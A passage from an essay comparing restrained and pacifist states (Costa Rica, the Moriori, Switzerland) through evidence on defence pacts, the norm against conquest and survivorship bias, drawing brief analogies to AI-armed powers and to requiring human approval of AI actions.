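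Abarca and Ramírez-Varas put more weight on the coups that didn't happen. Wealthy opponents of Figueres wanted to remove him but had no army, so they had to ask Somoza for one. Costa Rica has had no coup attempt since 1955, in a region that had 97 between 1951 and 2010. Giving up its army reduced the threat from the country's own officers but left it more exposed to its neighbours. The treaty protected it from much of that danger, and giving up the army might have been a bad decision without it.

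### Do defensive alliances work?

In a defence pact such as the Rio Treaty, states promise to fight for one another if somebody attacks. The political scientists Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds found that states with such pacts are less likely to become targets, and no more likely to attack others. According to Williams's *Alliances and War*, they left out secret treaties, which can't deter anyone who doesn't know about them, and treaties that wouldn't apply to the particular attacker. Where only one side had promised to help, they counted the pact only for the state that could expect the help. Williams's own, cruder test on data from 1816 to 2014 found no effect in either direction, and he suspects that it included too many irrelevant treaties.

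Other researchers think alliances can cause the wars they are meant to prevent. A new pact may alarm a rival, or give it a reason to attack before the allies grow stronger. Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers found that alliances do not prevent war, according to the Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015). Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017) that their own result held under many of the changes their critics had made, and that the one change that really mattered was unsuitable for testing deterrence.

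A later paper, *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, suggests that both camps included cases they should have left out. It reanalyses their data and finds signs that pacts provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do. If that is right, Costa Rica was the kind of country that pacts help protect, since it had clashed repeatedly with Nicaragua.

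One difficulty is that states don't join alliances at random. A country in danger has more reason to look for allies, so allied countries may suffer more attacks than unallied ones even if every pact helps. The opposite bias is also possible, because a strong state may prefer to protect countries that nobody is likely to attack.

A promise of help deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it. Suppose an aggressor has an 80 per cent chance of beating a small state alone and a 20 per cent chance if the state's ally joins in, and will attack if its chance is better than even. The ally's promise then prevents war only if the aggressor thinks the ally is more likely than not to come. Promises that stop short of a commitment to fight may deter little. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and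 Britain that they would respect its borders. None of them promised to fight for it, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

Leeds, writing in Good Authority (2024), notes that weaker countries often offer concessions to a stronger ally, such as military bases or diplomatic support. A restrained state may keep its territory through such an alliance while its protector gains influence over what it does. The state can still benefit overall, but a measure that counts only surviving states doesn't capture this loss of influence.

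### The norm against conquest

A state without allies may still benefit from a general rule against taking land by force. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids members to use force against one another's territory. Outright conquest has become much rarer since then, although seizures of small areas have continued. The political scientist Mark Zacher calculated in 2001 that about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 per cent afterwards.

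Kuwait is the best example of the rule against conquest being enforced. Iraq annexed it in August 1990, and within seven months a coalition of more than 30 countries had driven the Iraqi army out. But Kuwait also had a great deal of oil. East Timor, which had little that the great powers needed, got no such help when Indonesia invaded in 1975. Most governments never recognised the annexation, and East Timor became independent in 2002, but by then the invasion and occupation had killed at least 100,000 people.

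It is hard to say how much of the decline in conquest the norm against it explains. Nuclear weapons spread over the same decades, the United States became the strongest military power, and trade gave countries an easier way to get what they wanted. Any of these might have reduced conquest without a norm. Fazal gives the norm much of the credit, and fears that Russian success in Ukraine would weaken it. In October 2022, 143 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and only five voted against. The vote showed that the norm still had wide support, but it did not make Russia withdraw its army.

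### Refusing aggression or refusing all force

Nunuku's law forbade killing, even in self-defence. Most restrained states won't start a war but will fight if attacked, which usually makes them far safer than they would be if they refused all force.

A defender that couldn't win a war can still deter one if the attacker would lose more than it gained by conquest, as in the earlier example of a country that used AI to defend its land and machines. Switzerland relied partly on this reasoning in the Second World War, when it mobilised several hundred thousand soldiers and prepared to retreat into the Alps. It also traded with Germany, which made it useful as well as hard to conquer. But an army isn't always enough. Belgium had one in both 1914 and 1940, and Germany still invaded.

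A state that refuses to attack gives up whatever it could have gained by attacking. Often that is very little, because conquerors tend to provoke coalitions against themselves. The loss is much greater when power is shifting fast. In the earlier example of a declining state, a war now was worth 144 units to it, and it could count on at most 28 units in the next decade, once its rival had become stronger. If it holds half of this decade's 100 units and is willing to defend itself but not to attack, it can expect no more than 50 + 28 = 78 units in all. It then loses nearly half of what it could have had by attacking.

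A principal that makes its AI wait for human approval may defend itself too slowly, but it usually has not renounced self-defence or even aggression. It is more like a country with a good army and a slow mobilisation plan than like the Moriori. Allies that can hold off an attacker for a few days might solve most of the problem.

### The groups that left no record

Historians know about the Moriori council partly because survivors wrote about it. In 1862 the remaining elders sent the governor a 131-page petition that listed the people who had died. If the invaders had killed everyone, much less evidence would exist. Other peaceful groups may have disappeared without anyone writing down what they believed.

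Pacifism can seem more successful than it was if historians know about fewer of the groups that perished. Suppose there were 100 pacifist groups, and that 45 of the 50 with a protector survived, but only 5 of the 50 without one. If historians know about every survivor but only a fifth of the groups that perished, their records will contain 50 survivors and 10 failures. Pacifism will seem to have worked five times out of six, when it actually worked half the time overall and one time in ten without a protector.

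The opposite error is also possible, because armed groups perish too, and people seldom blame their deaths on their willingness to fight. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama had plenty of weapons, but stronger tribes had already pushed them out of their homeland in Taranaki. Nearly all the states that died violently after 1816 had armies. The right comparison is between groups that faced similar enemies but made different choices about whether to fight, and very few such pairs exist.

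### When nobody stands outside the contest

The Amish live under a government that doesn't compete with them for anything they have. If a few AI-armed powers were fighting over the whole future, there might be no such government. But a protector doesn't have to be neutral. The United States helped Costa Rica during the Cold War, partly because it wanted a stable and friendly region. A small restrained state could likewise find a protector among the competitors if it had something to offer, such as resources, bases or votes.

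A small state that relies on a protector can't be safer than the protector is. If the protector has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the contest and, if it survives, a 90 per cent chance of still wanting to help, the small state has a 72 per cent chance of keeping its place. Even if the small state kept its place, the protector would decide most of what happened elsewhere. The largest powers can't rely on a protector, because nobody is strong enough to protect them.

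The internal benefits that Costa Rica enjoyed would last only as long as its borders did. Later redress would be even less likely. Moriori waited more than 180 years for their settlement, and got it because New Zealand by then had courts and voters who cared about what had happened. A victor that held all power permanently would face no outside pressure to reconsider.

Restrained parties can defend each other through a pact, without an outside protector. Suppose one ruthless power has 40 per cent of all military strength and three restrained ones have 20 per cent each. With a decisiveness of 2, each restrained power has a 20 per cent chance of beating the ruthless one alone, but the three together have a 69 per cent chance. This is a version of the idea that a majority can stop a minority, and it works only if each member fights when another is attacked. States that refuse only aggression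 can promise to do that. A group that refuses all force could offer its allies money or food, but they would have to do its fighting, as British troops and frontier settlers did for the Quakers.
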